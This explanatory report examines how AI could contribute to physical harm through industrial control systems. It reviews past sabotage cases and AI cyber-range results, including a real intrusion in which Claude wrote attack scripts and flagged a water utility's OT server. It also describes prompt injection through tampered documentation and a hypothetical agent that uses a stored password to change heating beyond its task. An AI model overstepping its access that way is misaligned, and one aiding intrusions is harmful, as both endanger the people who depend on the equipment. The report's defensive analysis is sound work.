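# How narrow AI could cause serious harm through networks and connected devices

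## How a network command can become a physical injury

Computers now operate much of the machinery people depend on. They open valves at waterworks, trip circuit breakers, brake cars, meter drugs into patients and switch on heaters, and many are connected to a network. A software error or an intrusion can therefore cause a machine to injure someone or leave a town without water. Since at least 2018, researchers have asked how much of this harm could come from AI systems well short of general intelligence.

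A narrow AI system is competent at a limited range of tasks, such as recognising faces or forecasting demand for electricity. Connected devices, also called the "Internet of Things" (IoT), are physical products with a network connection, such as thermostats, cameras, cars and infusion pumps. Industrial control systems, also called operational technology (OT), are the computers and networks that run physical processes in plants and utilities. Serious harm means death, severe injury, or the loss of an essential service to many people. A global catastrophe is harm on a scale that threatens civilisation or human survival.

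The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how industrial plants once ran proprietary protocols on specialised hardware, isolated from other systems. Engineers later adopted ordinary computers, operating systems and network protocols. This let business offices connect to plant systems and technicians log in remotely, but it also removed much of the equipment's isolation.

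### The control loop

In a block of flats, for example, a sensor in the hot water pipe measures the temperature. A controller compares the reading with a set point, say 45 degrees Celsius, and works out how far to open a valve that mixes hot water with cold. Moving the valve changes the temperature of the water in a tenant's shower. Engineers call this arrangement a control loop, and the part that moves (a valve, a breaker, a motor) an actuator. A refinery uses the same kind of loop with bigger parts. According to NIST, some loops complete a cycle in milliseconds and others take minutes.

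In a plant, the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and runs a program to operate valves, pumps, motors or breakers. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems let an operator oversee many sites from one place. They collect readings from each site, display them and send back new set points, or target values. Operators of water systems, pipelines, railways and electricity grids all use SCADA.

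A controller acts on the readings it receives. If the sensor fails and reads 30 degrees when the water is at 60, the controller opens the hot side further, as programmed. So a dangerous process also needs a safety system, separate from normal control, that brings the process to a safe state when it crosses a limit. In the flats this might be a mechanical valve at the shower, with a wax element that expands in the heat and chokes off the hot supply. No message sent over a network can change how the wax behaves. Large plants often use computers instead. IADC Lexicon's *Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, a glossary entry from the drilling industry, allows for safety functions that are physically separate from process control and also for ones that share a system with it. An intruder who gets into a shared system may reach both the control and the protection.

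### Six steps from cause to harm

A risk pathway is a chain of steps from an initial cause to a harm, all of which must occur for the harm to happen. For networked equipment, the chain has six steps, which the hot water example can illustrate.

1. Initiating cause. Someone sets out to do damage, or something goes wrong unprompted, such as a failed sensor or a bad software update.
2. Access. The cause reaches a system that can influence the equipment. An intruder obtains the landlord's remote login, for example. A faulty controller has its access already.
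3. Command. An instruction or a false reading changes the controller's output. The set point goes from 45 degrees to 70.
4. Physical effect. The valve opens and the pipe fills with scalding water.
5. Failed protection. The mechanical valve has seized, or nobody ever fitted one, and no alarm reaches a person in time to act.
6. Exposed people. A tenant is under the shower and cannot get out of the way quickly enough.

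If any link in this chain is missing, nobody is injured. If the landlord never installs remote control, the intruder has no access. If the limiter works, the water is only lukewarm and the worst result is a complaint. With small changes, the chain also describes the loss of a service. The physical effect is then that a pump stops, and the people exposed are those who needed the water.

Most of the incidents that NIST lists as ones an operator should expect fall in the middle of the chain from network command to injury. They include unauthorised changes to commands or alarm thresholds, and false information on an operator's screen, which can hide a change or lead the operator to make a harmful one. NIST lists interference with safety systems separately, as something that "could endanger human life".

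For a bad command to scald hundreds of tenants rather than one, it has to reach many controllers, and the protection has to fail at many showers on the same day. That is unlikely if the failures are independent, but much more likely if all fifty blocks share one SCADA login and the same defective model of limiter. Engineers call it common-cause failure when several components fail together because they share a flaw, a supplier or a dependency. Most arguments about large-scale harm depend on whether the protection step, as well as the command step, has a common cause of failure.

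### Three roles for AI

An attacker might use AI to write the convincing email that gets the landlord's password, or to help find a flaw in the remote-access software. The AI does nothing to the valve itself, and the rest of the attack can run as it would have without AI.

Harm can also begin with a failure in an AI system that controls the equipment or advises the person who does. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight partner agencies, is largely about such failures. A model may drift, meaning that the plant has changed so much that the model's training data no longer represent it. Poor sensor data may cause errors in its output. It may raise false alarms until operators are too distracted to notice a true one, or work well for so long that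 they forget how to run the equipment by hand. An attacker may also manipulate it, for instance by prompt injection, which means placing text in material the system reads so that it treats the text as an instruction. Because large language models can also fabricate plausible data, the guidance says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

CISA sorts uses of AI by the Purdue Model, a standard layered map of a plant that runs from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Small predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and some modern PLCs run one to spot anomalies or to hold a known safe state. Language models typically sit at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. CISA is describing normal practice and gives no count of installations. It also warns that vendors increasingly build AI into their devices,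 some of which may need an internet connection to work. Its fully worked example is mild, a model that predicts generator failures thirty days ahead. The only risk CISA lists for it is that the owner replaces equipment too early, although a missed failure would surely be worse.

CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Human oversight works for decisions that take minutes, but NIST points out that some processes need a speed and regularity that people cannot reliably supply, which is why automatic controllers exist. When a control loop runs in milliseconds, another machine has to provide the protection.

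The remaining role is that of the AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a device interface. Suppose the landlord asks one for a report on energy use. The agent finds a stored password, logs in to the heating controls and turns the boiler down to lower the bill. It went beyond its instructions because it had the means to, without any attack or any model misreading a sensor. CISA recommends pushing data out of the plant network for analysis so that the AI system has no standing connection back in, which would stop the agent at the access step.

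Real events may well mix these roles. *SoK*, short for "systematization of knowledge", is a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026). It describes an imagined electricity transmission company that uses a vendor's AI assistant, which draws on manuals, incident tickets and supplier advisories. An adversary tampers with one of those sources. During a busy shift, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that appears to follow procedure, and a tired operator carries it out.

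The adversary in this case works through the documentation and never touches the grid's controls. An authorised employee gives the command, so a defence that looks only for intruders in the control network would not detect the attack. Protection settings may change and neighbouring systems may come under strain, but Thapa and colleagues do not follow the case as far as a blackout or an injured person. Measured against the six steps, the scenario shows how a bad command could arise, but it does not establish that protection would fail or that people would be exposed.

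### Where the worry came from

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, *AI & Society*, 2018) sorted possible AI catastrophes by how capable the AI would be, and concluded that those involving less capable AI had received too little attention. Most debate was about either unemployment or superintelligence. It gave less attention to risks in between, such as computer viruses that use some narrow AI and are more sophisticated than existing viruses but far less capable than a general intelligence.

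They argued that few computer control systems in 2018 could directly harm people, but that automation and the Internet of Things would soon create many that could. Future viruses would be able to model and adapt to their surroundings, and would use human language well enough to trick people by email or chat. They might also be superhuman at one useful task, such as finding software flaws. None of this requires a machine that improves itself. The threat would grow if superintelligence arrived late, since dangerous hardware would have more time to spread.

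The premise about 2018 is hard to accept as it stands. NIST finds operational technology in all sixteen sectors that the US government counts as critical infrastructure, including chemicals, dams and nuclear reactors, and much of that technology is older than the paper. Perhaps the paper was referring to robots and cars, but hardware that can injure people existed before the smart home.

In Turchin and Denkenberger's scenarios, intruders take over the autopilots of airliners and crash the planes into nuclear power stations. Other scenarios have self-driving cars hunting pedestrians, household robots attacking their owners, and home electrical systems and phones short-circuiting and starting fires. Infected factories could produce toxic chemicals, and a large enough infrastructure failure could cause famine and the collapse of technological civilisation. The two researchers deliberately left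 out some scenarios to avoid giving terrorists ideas.

Most entries in the paper's list give a cause and a physical effect but skip the steps between. The sentence on house fires does not mention fuses or circuit breakers. The entry on airliners cites the number of nuclear facilities (around 1,000), the thousands of large planes in the air at any moment, the attacks of 2001 and a 2013 report that someone had hacked a plane, but it does not discuss what the pilots would be doing. The list is a reasonable set of things to investigate, but it provides very little evidence that any of them is likely, and the paper leaves estimating their relative probabilities to future work.

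They were more cautious about global catastrophe, by which they meant human extinction or the end of civilisation. They thought the affected hardware would have to be spread across the world or able to act across it. A virus in nuclear weapon controls would need to reach only a few systems because each is so powerful, whereas their route to extinction through robots involves billions of highly autonomous ones. The software would also have to adapt to many platforms and get many people to install it. They conceded that a virus confined to one domain, such as cars or factories, would not cause extinction. That would take many outbreaks at once or a single program able to affect almost all computerised systems, and in either case somebody would have to build the software deliberately for maximum damage. They had in mind a military weapon like Stuxnet, the program that disrupted Iran's nuclear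 work.

Turchin and Denkenberger also suggested that if such viruses appeared gradually, antivirus companies could prepare, and people could switch off the most vulnerable systems. Switching systems off would work for household robots but rather badly for the water supply. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves argue that industries are coming to depend on computers so completely that turning them off would leave people without food, heating and medication.

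*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), published the same year, is more sober. It followed a 2017 workshop in Oxford and covers only deliberate misuse, with technology that existed or was plausible within five years. It predicts that AI will make attacks easier, so that more people could attempt them, more often and against more targets. Its chapter on physical security deals mainly with drones and other robots that attackers buy and deploy themselves, without having to break into anyone else's system. A smaller part covers hijacking other people's machines. It calls the Internet of Things "highly insecure" and a route by which attackers might take over AI systems that control something important, possibly with worse results than if people had been in control.

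Their most useful point is that a single attack can make many robots fail together if one AI system directs them all from a central server, or if they run identical AI systems and receive the same misleading input. This is another common-cause failure, but it can affect many machines without an adaptable virus, because uniform equipment lets a simple attack spread widely. A mixture of makes and models would normally limit the spread, unless the malicious software could adapt to each one, as Turchin and Denkenberger feared.

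Brundage and colleagues noted that a company such as Google can protect many users of a digital service at once, whereas a physical attack can happen anywhere. Nets, lasers and radar are expensive, so they are used at airports and military bases but not on crowded streets. Intervening with manufacturers looked more promising, because DJI then held about 70 percent of the consumer drone market and a regulator could in principle have required it to harden its products. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledged that they knew of no publicly documented attack using AI.

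### Why "narrow" is an awkward word

In 2018, "narrow AI" meant a program that did one kind of thing. Turchin and Denkenberger extended the term to include a "robotic brain" with some natural language, which they thought might appear as early as 2024, but they still had a specialized system in mind. Language-model agents do not fit that description. Thapa and colleagues contrast narrow AI with frontier AI, which they define as AI that adapts in context, reasons across different sources of information, uses external tools and supports partly autonomous work. By that definition, an agent that reads a pump manual, writes a program and emails the supplier is not narrow.

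Calling it generally intelligent would overstate its abilities, given CISA's warning about fabricated data. So the term "narrow AI" has to cover everything short of general intelligence, from a small model inside a PLC that does a single job to an agent that can attempt most office work. The 2018 argument required a virus that could adapt to many platforms and write believable messages. That was a guess at the time, supported by some early experiments in generating text with neural networks. The breadth of newer language models makes that condition easier to meet, but it doesn't affect the wax in the shower valve.

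## How intruders have damaged industrial equipment

Intruders have used computer networks to wreck uranium centrifuges, black out parts of Ukraine, cut off heating in freezing weather and set fire to supermarket refrigerators. The best documented cases date from 2009 to 2026, and attackers needed no AI for most of them. Many attacks interrupted services and some broke equipment, but as far as is publicly known, the machinery injured no one.

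### Why access is not enough

An intruder in a refinery's control network may find thousands of readings and settings, many of them labelled only with a code. To cause damage on purpose, the intruder has to work out which valve feeds which vessel, how quickly the pressure climbs once that valve closes, and at what pressure something breaks. Other control loops will also detect the rising pressure and act to lower it. Some of this knowledge is in engineering drawings, which intruders do steal, and some is held by people who have run the plant for years.

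Stopping a process takes much less knowledge than damaging the equipment. Anyone who can switch off a pump, or lock the operators out of its controller, can interrupt a service without understanding the hydraulics. The knowledge required also depends on the equipment. A freezer's temperature setting, for example, is labeled "temperature", so an intruder can identify it without specialist knowledge.

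The intruder must then get past the protection. Suppose the pressure in a vessel starts to rise. An alarm sounds in the control room, and an operator can reduce the feed from the screen or, if the screen does not respond, send someone to close the valve by hand. If nobody acts, the safety system cuts off the feed when the pressure reaches a higher limit. If that fails too, the pressure pushes open a relief valve held shut by a spring. On an electrical network, a protective relay measures the current and opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second of a fault.

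Engineers stack these layers so that a dangerous event gets through only if all of them fail. Suppose, for illustration, that the operator misses one alarm in ten, and that the safety system and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred when the plant needs them. If the failures are independent, all three occur together in 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 of cases, or one dangerous event in 100,000. If an intruder feeds the operator false readings and disables the safety system, only the relief valve is left. One event in a hundred then gets through, a thousand times as many as before.

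### The operator's window

How much an operator can do depends on how fast the process moves. For example, an intruder might start the pumps and close the outlet of a water tank with 50 cubic metres of spare volume, so that the net inflow is 100 cubic metres an hour. The operator then has 30 minutes to notice the problem, find that the controls don't respond, drive to the site and shut a valve before the tank overflows.

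In practice the operator has less time to act, because they first have to find out about the problem. If the high-level alarm sounds when 20 cubic metres of space remain, the operator has 12 minutes. Someone who needs 25 minutes to get there arrives 13 minutes late, after about 22 cubic metres of water have overflowed. If the intruder has frozen the level reading, the alarm never sounds, and the operator may first learn of the overflow when a neighbour phones to report water in their garden.

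A float switch wired into the pump's power supply would prevent the overflow in all these versions. It cuts the power when rising water lifts it, regardless of what the controller or screen shows.

Other processes leave very different amounts of time to respond. When a breaker opens, the lights go out at once, so the operator can only shorten the outage. Flats cool over many hours after the heating stops. Food in a warming freezer also takes hours to spoil, which gives staff plenty of time to act during the day but is little help at night when the shop is empty.

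### Attacks designed for one plant

Stuxnet is the clearest case of intruders who understood the industrial process they were attacking. The program reached the Siemens controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where it changed the speed of the centrifuges while replaying normal readings to the operators. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems specialist who analyzed the code, found that an earlier version had targeted the equipment that protected the centrifuges from excess gas pressure. The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2010 that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010.

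Iran had spare centrifuges and kept enriching uranium, so the damage only caused a delay. Stuxnet spread to around 100,000 computers, but it did not disrupt processes at other factories, because its developers had used detailed knowledge of Natanz to make it act only on controllers arranged like those there.

In 2017 intruders attacked the safety system at a petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. They installed malicious software, later named Triton, on the controllers that shut the process down in an emergency. Those controllers run several processors side by side and compare the results. In June and again in August the comparison failed, apparently because of a mistake in the intruders' code, and the controllers shut down the part of the plant they protected, as they do whenever they detect an internal fault. The company lost production, but nobody was hurt.

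The intruders' goal is unclear. They could have stopped production with far less effort, so many analysts believe they were preparing to block a shutdown during a real emergency. To cause an explosion, they would also have had to create that emergency by using the ordinary controls to drive the process into a dangerous state. The plant's owner learned of the intrusion only because the protection system still worked and interrupted production by shutting the plant down.

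### Electricity and heating

Ukraine has suffered three of the best-known attacks on energy supplies. On 23 December 2015, intruders used the control software of three electricity distribution companies to open breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to around 225,000 customers for one to six hours. They had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months. They also ruined the devices that connected the substations to the control rooms, so operators could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove out and closed them by hand, and the companies ran those substations manually for months.

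On 17 December 2016, purpose-built malicious software opened the breakers at a single transmission substation north of Kyiv. Part of the capital had no electricity for about an hour, until engineers restored it by hand. The software also tried to disable protective relays, but failed because the attackers had got the relays' network addresses wrong. Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security company Dragos, later argued that the attackers intended the blackout as only the first step. Engineers hurrying to reconnect the lines would have done so without protection, and could have burnt out equipment. Slowik inferred this plan from the code, and it remains the best explanation for why the software targeted the relays.

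In January 2024, attackers gained access to the controllers of the municipal heating company in Lviv. According to Dragos, they made the controllers report false measurements, and the system sent cold water to radiators. More than 600 apartment buildings lost heating and hot water for almost two days in sub-zero temperatures before staff restored service. Cold homes can kill frail people, although no public account links a death to this outage.

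The Polish attacks of 29 December 2025 also came in winter, during snowstorms. They hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy. The attackers damaged both industrial devices and office computers, a combination CERT Polska describes as rare in publicly reported attacks.

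Despite this, electricity generation and heat supply continued, according to Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland’s energy infrastructure*. The farms lost communications and remote control, but wind turbines can keep running without remote instructions. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked the program meant to wipe the computers. The outcome was very different from Lviv's, though the weather and the apparent intentions were similar.

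### Water systems

Small waterworks are attractive targets because many have controllers that anyone can reach over the internet. In November 2023 a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers, which the US government has tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, that regulated water pressure for two nearby townships. The intruders put an anti-Israel message on the controller's screen, an alarm went off, and staff switched the station to manual operation before customers noticed. Around the same time, an attack on the same make of controller in the west of Ireland left more than 150 households without water for two days.

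The intruders did cause a physical effect at Muleshoe, a Texas town of about 5,000 people. In January 2024 they used a remote-control screen to make a water tank overflow for 30 to 45 minutes, until officials disconnected the system and ran it by hand. The US Treasury put the loss at tens of thousands of gallons. At the inflow rate in the tank example, an overflow of that length would spill 50 to 75 cubic metres, or roughly 13,000 to 20,000 US gallons. The town's drinking water was unaffected.

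The campaign of July 2026 was much larger. On 26 and 27 July, a coordinated attack reached more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota and took one treatment plant offline for a few hours, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). Utilities in at least seven states soon reported incidents. CISA said attackers targeted more than 100 US water systems that month, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026), though they may have achieved nothing at some of them.

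In most of the reported cases, the attackers changed a controller's password and network address, which locked the operators out and cut the controller off. Some equipment then stopped working. The FBI listed loss of pressure and flooding among the effects. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, which helps explain why some utilities told customers to boil their water. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems* reports that state officials in Minnesota said the state's drinking water had stayed safe. Many of the affected utilities kept running by operating their equipment manually, some for long periods.

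None of this took much knowledge of water treatment. A related CISA advisory from 22 July describes more worrying attacks, in which intruders falsified what operators saw on their screens and disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns in controllers across several sectors. In the tank's case, no alarm would sound at 20 cubic metres, the automatic stop at the top would not work, and the screen would show a normal level throughout.

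News reports have linked the July campaign to Iran, and two groups with Iranian connections claimed the Minnesota attack. Turan (2026) reported in *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* that investigators had not reached a firm conclusion and were also considering whether the attackers had disguised their identity.

### A British generator and French refrigerators

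Also in July 2026, a suspected Iran-linked cyberattack reportedly stopped a small British power plant for four days. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) attributes both the duration and the suspicion of Iran to unnamed sources in *The Telegraph*. Michael Shanks, an energy minister, confirmed that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator" but did not name it. ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant ‘should concern every organization’* describes the plant as a gas generator.

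The loss had little effect on the national grid. Nobody has published what the intruders reached, so the four-day shutdown may have been for repairs or because the owner wanted to check everything before restarting. The case is therefore good evidence that an intrusion can stop a generator, but weak evidence that it can damage one.

France provides the best recent example of physical damage. On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 sites, mostly supermarkets but also butchers, food-processing plants and a slaughterhouse. French cyber and intelligence agencies jointly reported at least 15 fires, according to Martin's *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (2026). Temperatures reached 50 degrees Celsius for about six hours, according to The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on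 supermarket fridges* (2026), and one chain, Intermarché, estimated that it lost tens of millions of euros in a day.

Commercial freezers often contain electric heaters that melt frost off the coils, and these probably heated the cabinets in this attack. Fires broke out at 15 of the 700 sites, about 2 percent, so in most shops something kept the overheated cabinets from igniting, either a thermal cut-out or just materials that don't burn at 50 degrees. Nothing similar protected the food, so saving it depended on someone noticing the temperature at night, when the attack came.

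The attack also had a common cause, although it affected more than one manufacturer's products. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, said the affected units it had supplied were running outdated software, according to KSL's *Hackers heat French supermarket fridges, sparking fires and food losses*. ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, also knew of compromised controllers from another manufacturer, Copeland, according to its statement in Global Security Mag's *incident de sécurité ciblant les contrôleurs à distance des installations de réfrigération* (2026). The mixture of brands did not contain the attack, perhaps because shops had connected all of them to the internet in much the same way and every brand offers a temperature setting.

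The French government has attributed the October attack to a unit of the Revolutionary Guards, based on shared infrastructure, similar tools and traces of Farsi. Iran routinely denies such operations. The same attackers targeted several small hydroelectric plants, and ANSSI called the effects moderate.

A second wave in early November hit refrigeration in at least 11 European countries, this time including three sites of France's national blood service. *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that employees moved some of the blood to other cold stores and that none of it was damaged. The service avoided losses because its staff acted in time and had other cold storage available. The controllers were of a kind found in shops, but a hospital that needs blood for transfusions would be much less able to absorb the loss than a supermarket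 losing frozen food.

### Why the record is not worse

These are eleven cases, counted by campaign, with both waves of refrigeration attacks treated as one. Two clearly damaged the machinery that does the physical work: the centrifuges at Natanz and the French refrigerators. Attackers in Ukraine in 2015 and in Poland ruined control or communication devices but left the power lines and turbines intact. The remaining cases were interruptions and spills, except for the British generator, whose condition nobody has disclosed.

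In 2014, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security reported that intruders at an unnamed steelworks had made it impossible to shut down a blast furnace properly, causing massive damage. In 2022, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow published a video of what appeared to be a fire at an Iranian steelworks and claimed responsibility, but the steel company's chief executive said the company had thwarted the attack.

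Two of the eleven cases caused damage, but this proportion is not a failure rate, because incidents become famous partly when something happens. Most intrusions don't affect the industrial process, and there were more than a hundred targets in one month in the US water sector alone.

The public record is also incomplete. In August 2026, more than seven months after the December campaign, CERT Polska (2026) revealed that it had also reached a second heat and power plant. The British generator was so small that its owner had no legal duty to report the incident, according to a government source in Business Today's *Landmark hit*. In the summer of 2026, food spoiled in shops on US military bases when refrigerators warmed overnight. MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has not said whether a cyberattack was responsible.

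Under-reporting probably hides many more interruptions than deaths. A utility and its supplier can fix a stopped pump without telling anyone else, but inspectors investigate a worker's death and newspapers usually report it. An inspector could still record an intrusion as a faulty sensor, particularly at a small site that keeps no record of who logged in. The true number of injuries may therefore be above zero, but it would be surprising if dozens of fatal attacks had gone unrecognised.

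Attackers' restraint also explains part of the record. States can use sabotage to pressure an opponent without starting a war, and killing civilians would make that harder. Predatory Sparrow said it had taken care to protect workers at the steelworks. Experts cited by Business Today thought the British attack was more a demonstration than an attempt to hurt people. But restraint does not fit the other cases very well. People who cut off heating in January, or try to warm a blood bank, have accepted a risk to life, and whoever put Triton into a safety system was at least acquiring the means to kill. In Saudi Arabia and in Kyiv in 2016, the attackers' own mistakes helped prevent something worse, and they could correct those mistakes next time.

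Intruders have not had much trouble gaining access. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), the industrial security team of the Russian antivirus company, attributes most current incidents involving important production equipment to trivial security failings at the affected organisations, and says such incidents are becoming more common. There have been many break-ins with little damage from each, which also suggests that getting in is not the hard part.

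Intruders have done little damage to complex plants, probably because the processes are hard to understand and the independent protection is hard to defeat. The attack on Natanz required a program written for that one plant, and the Triton attackers failed at a plant they had studied closely. This explanation is much weaker for simple equipment in shops and small waterworks, where a stranger can guess what most settings do and protection may depend entirely on a member of staff being awake. People have been safe there mainly because a single freezer or water tank cannot do much harm, which is less reassuring when an attacker can reach 700 sites in one night.

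## What AI adds to attacks on industrial systems

Intruders have found it easier to get into complex plants than to damage them, so how much AI adds depends on which stage of an attack it helps with. An attacker typically enters a company's office network, crosses to the control network, learns how the industrial process works and then disrupts or damages it. At each stage, AI might save time, supply expertise the attacker lacks, or do something no attacker could do before.

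There is good evidence that AI saves attackers time, especially on office networks. The evidence that it can replace an expert is weaker the closer an attack gets to the machinery. No public test or incident shows AI doing something to industrial equipment that a skilled engineer could not have done, and nobody has publicly linked AI to an attack that caused physical damage.

### The office network

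Much of the evidence about this stage comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) starts its ranges after the break-in, so they measure what an AI agent can do once it has access, not how it gets in. The ranges it reported on in May 2026 were small and undefended. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

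In December AISI published results from a harder range, "Zero Energy". It simulates a company that does sensitive research and has protections a careful firm would install, such as security software on each computer and a separate workstation for administrators. AISI planted no route for the attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the research part of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 and 12 of 12, respectively. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

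AISI has no product to sell, and it disclosed the test's limits. It switched off the models' safeguards. No security team was monitoring the network, so the models could work for 15 hours without anyone responding. The network contained no industrial equipment. A setup mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although without a login. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided, given the standard of security the NCSC commonly finds.

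AISI also saw the models build their own tools and find ways past the hardened services, which had not happened on its earlier ranges. This is the closest the evidence comes to showing a new capability, though human security researchers do the same things.

Other tests found clearer limits. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open collection of ranges, concluded that frontier systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. In September, Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm and defence contractor, claimed in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that a leading model could now carry out a whole network intrusion alone. But all nine frontier models tested in the same research scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large piece of production software, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*.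 Every model scored near the maximum on a flaw that the testers had planted. Tests with planted flaws evidently overstate the models' ability, which is a reason to give Zero Energy more weight than the ranges before it.

### From the office to the plant

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the most detailed field case. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials in late February. They then brought in Dragos to assess the threat to control systems at one victim, Monterrey's water and drainage utility, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*.

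Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, and OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. The main program Claude wrote had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, all based on publicly known techniques. Claude kept revising it as parts failed. A separate tool for directing compromised computers went from a basic version to a professional one in two days.

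The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and used Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that passed data between the industrial equipment and the office, identified its role, and flagged it as a valuable target. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had been interested in industrial equipment before then. Claude read the vendor's documentation and ran an automated password-guessing attack on the server. The attack failed, and Dragos saw no evidence that the attacker ever reached the control systems.

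Claude's contribution was to point out the server to an attacker who was not looking for one. This matters because many criminals break into office networks to steal data, and few of them have ever thought about industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) goes too far in arguing that Claude supplied knowledge of the process, the scarce ingredient in industrial sabotage. Once Claude recognised the server, the attacker knew that there was equipment behind it, but not which pump feeds which district or what happens to the pressure when that pump stops. An online search for the product's name would have revealed about as much.

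Dragos estimates that Claude identified the server within hours of gaining access and that a person would have taken considerably longer. This comparison is based on its analysts' experience, since nobody ran the same intrusion without AI. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, which the report recommends, so it would profit from alarm and has no obvious reason to understate the danger. Yet the report concludes that current models offer attackers no new industrial capabilities, and that Dragos has not seen AI disrupt infrastructure autonomously in real attacks.

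Models got much further in an isolated laboratory that Booz Allen built in Chantilly, Virginia, to imitate a factory. It had hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real PLCs, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm, on a network divided into the zones a working factory would use. Operators told the models where each part of the network began and ended but gave them no engineering documents. The models achieved all eight objectives the firm set, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

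According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a person had to approve every attempt by the models to exploit a flaw and every action with a physical effect. These approvals made the test safe and may also have caught some mistakes.

Sixteen minutes is far less than the 15 hours at Zero Energy, but the tasks were different, and much of the gap probably comes from the targets. In Chantilly the models mostly used default passwords and the equipment's own protocols, some of which do not check who is sending a command. A skilled engineer could have done the same, though Help Net Security notes that the work used to take several specialists and days of effort. At this stage, AI saves time and replaces some expertise, mainly where the defences are poor.

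Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the result. It sells industrial network monitoring, as its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises, and it launched a product for misleading AI attackers alongside its September report. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the firm chose the objectives and the environment and did not name the two models, and that other researchers would need to repeat the work. A perfect score may also mean that the objectives were so easy that they did not reveal where the models fail. The 16-minute figure comes from a single run, which may have been the fastest.

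### Learning the process

Two attacks in Israel illustrate how much process knowledge matters. At a food producer, an intruder changed valve settings on a refrigeration system so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Like Natanz and the French refrigerators, this is one of the rare cases in which intruders clearly ruined machinery. The other attack used ZionSiphon, a malicious program aimed at water treatment and desalination plants. A coding error made it delete itself. According to Help Net Security, the security company Darktrace also found that the function meant to raise chlorine levels and water pressure only added text to a file.

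A current language model could probably have found ZionSiphon's coding error in minutes. Writing the missing function is harder, because the malware's author would need to know how a particular plant doses its chlorine and which alarms would sound. Some of that information is in textbooks and manuals that models were trained on, but the rest is specific to the plant.

Frenos, a company that sells simulated attacks on industrial networks, ran the largest test of how well AI models plan such attacks. It put ten unnamed models through 16,980 tests, of which 13,884 were individual decisions, 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 were simulated runs. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that three leading commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 percent of attempts. Among open-weight models, which anyone can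 download and run, the best non-American one succeeded in 36.2 percent of attempts and the best American one in 5.2 percent.

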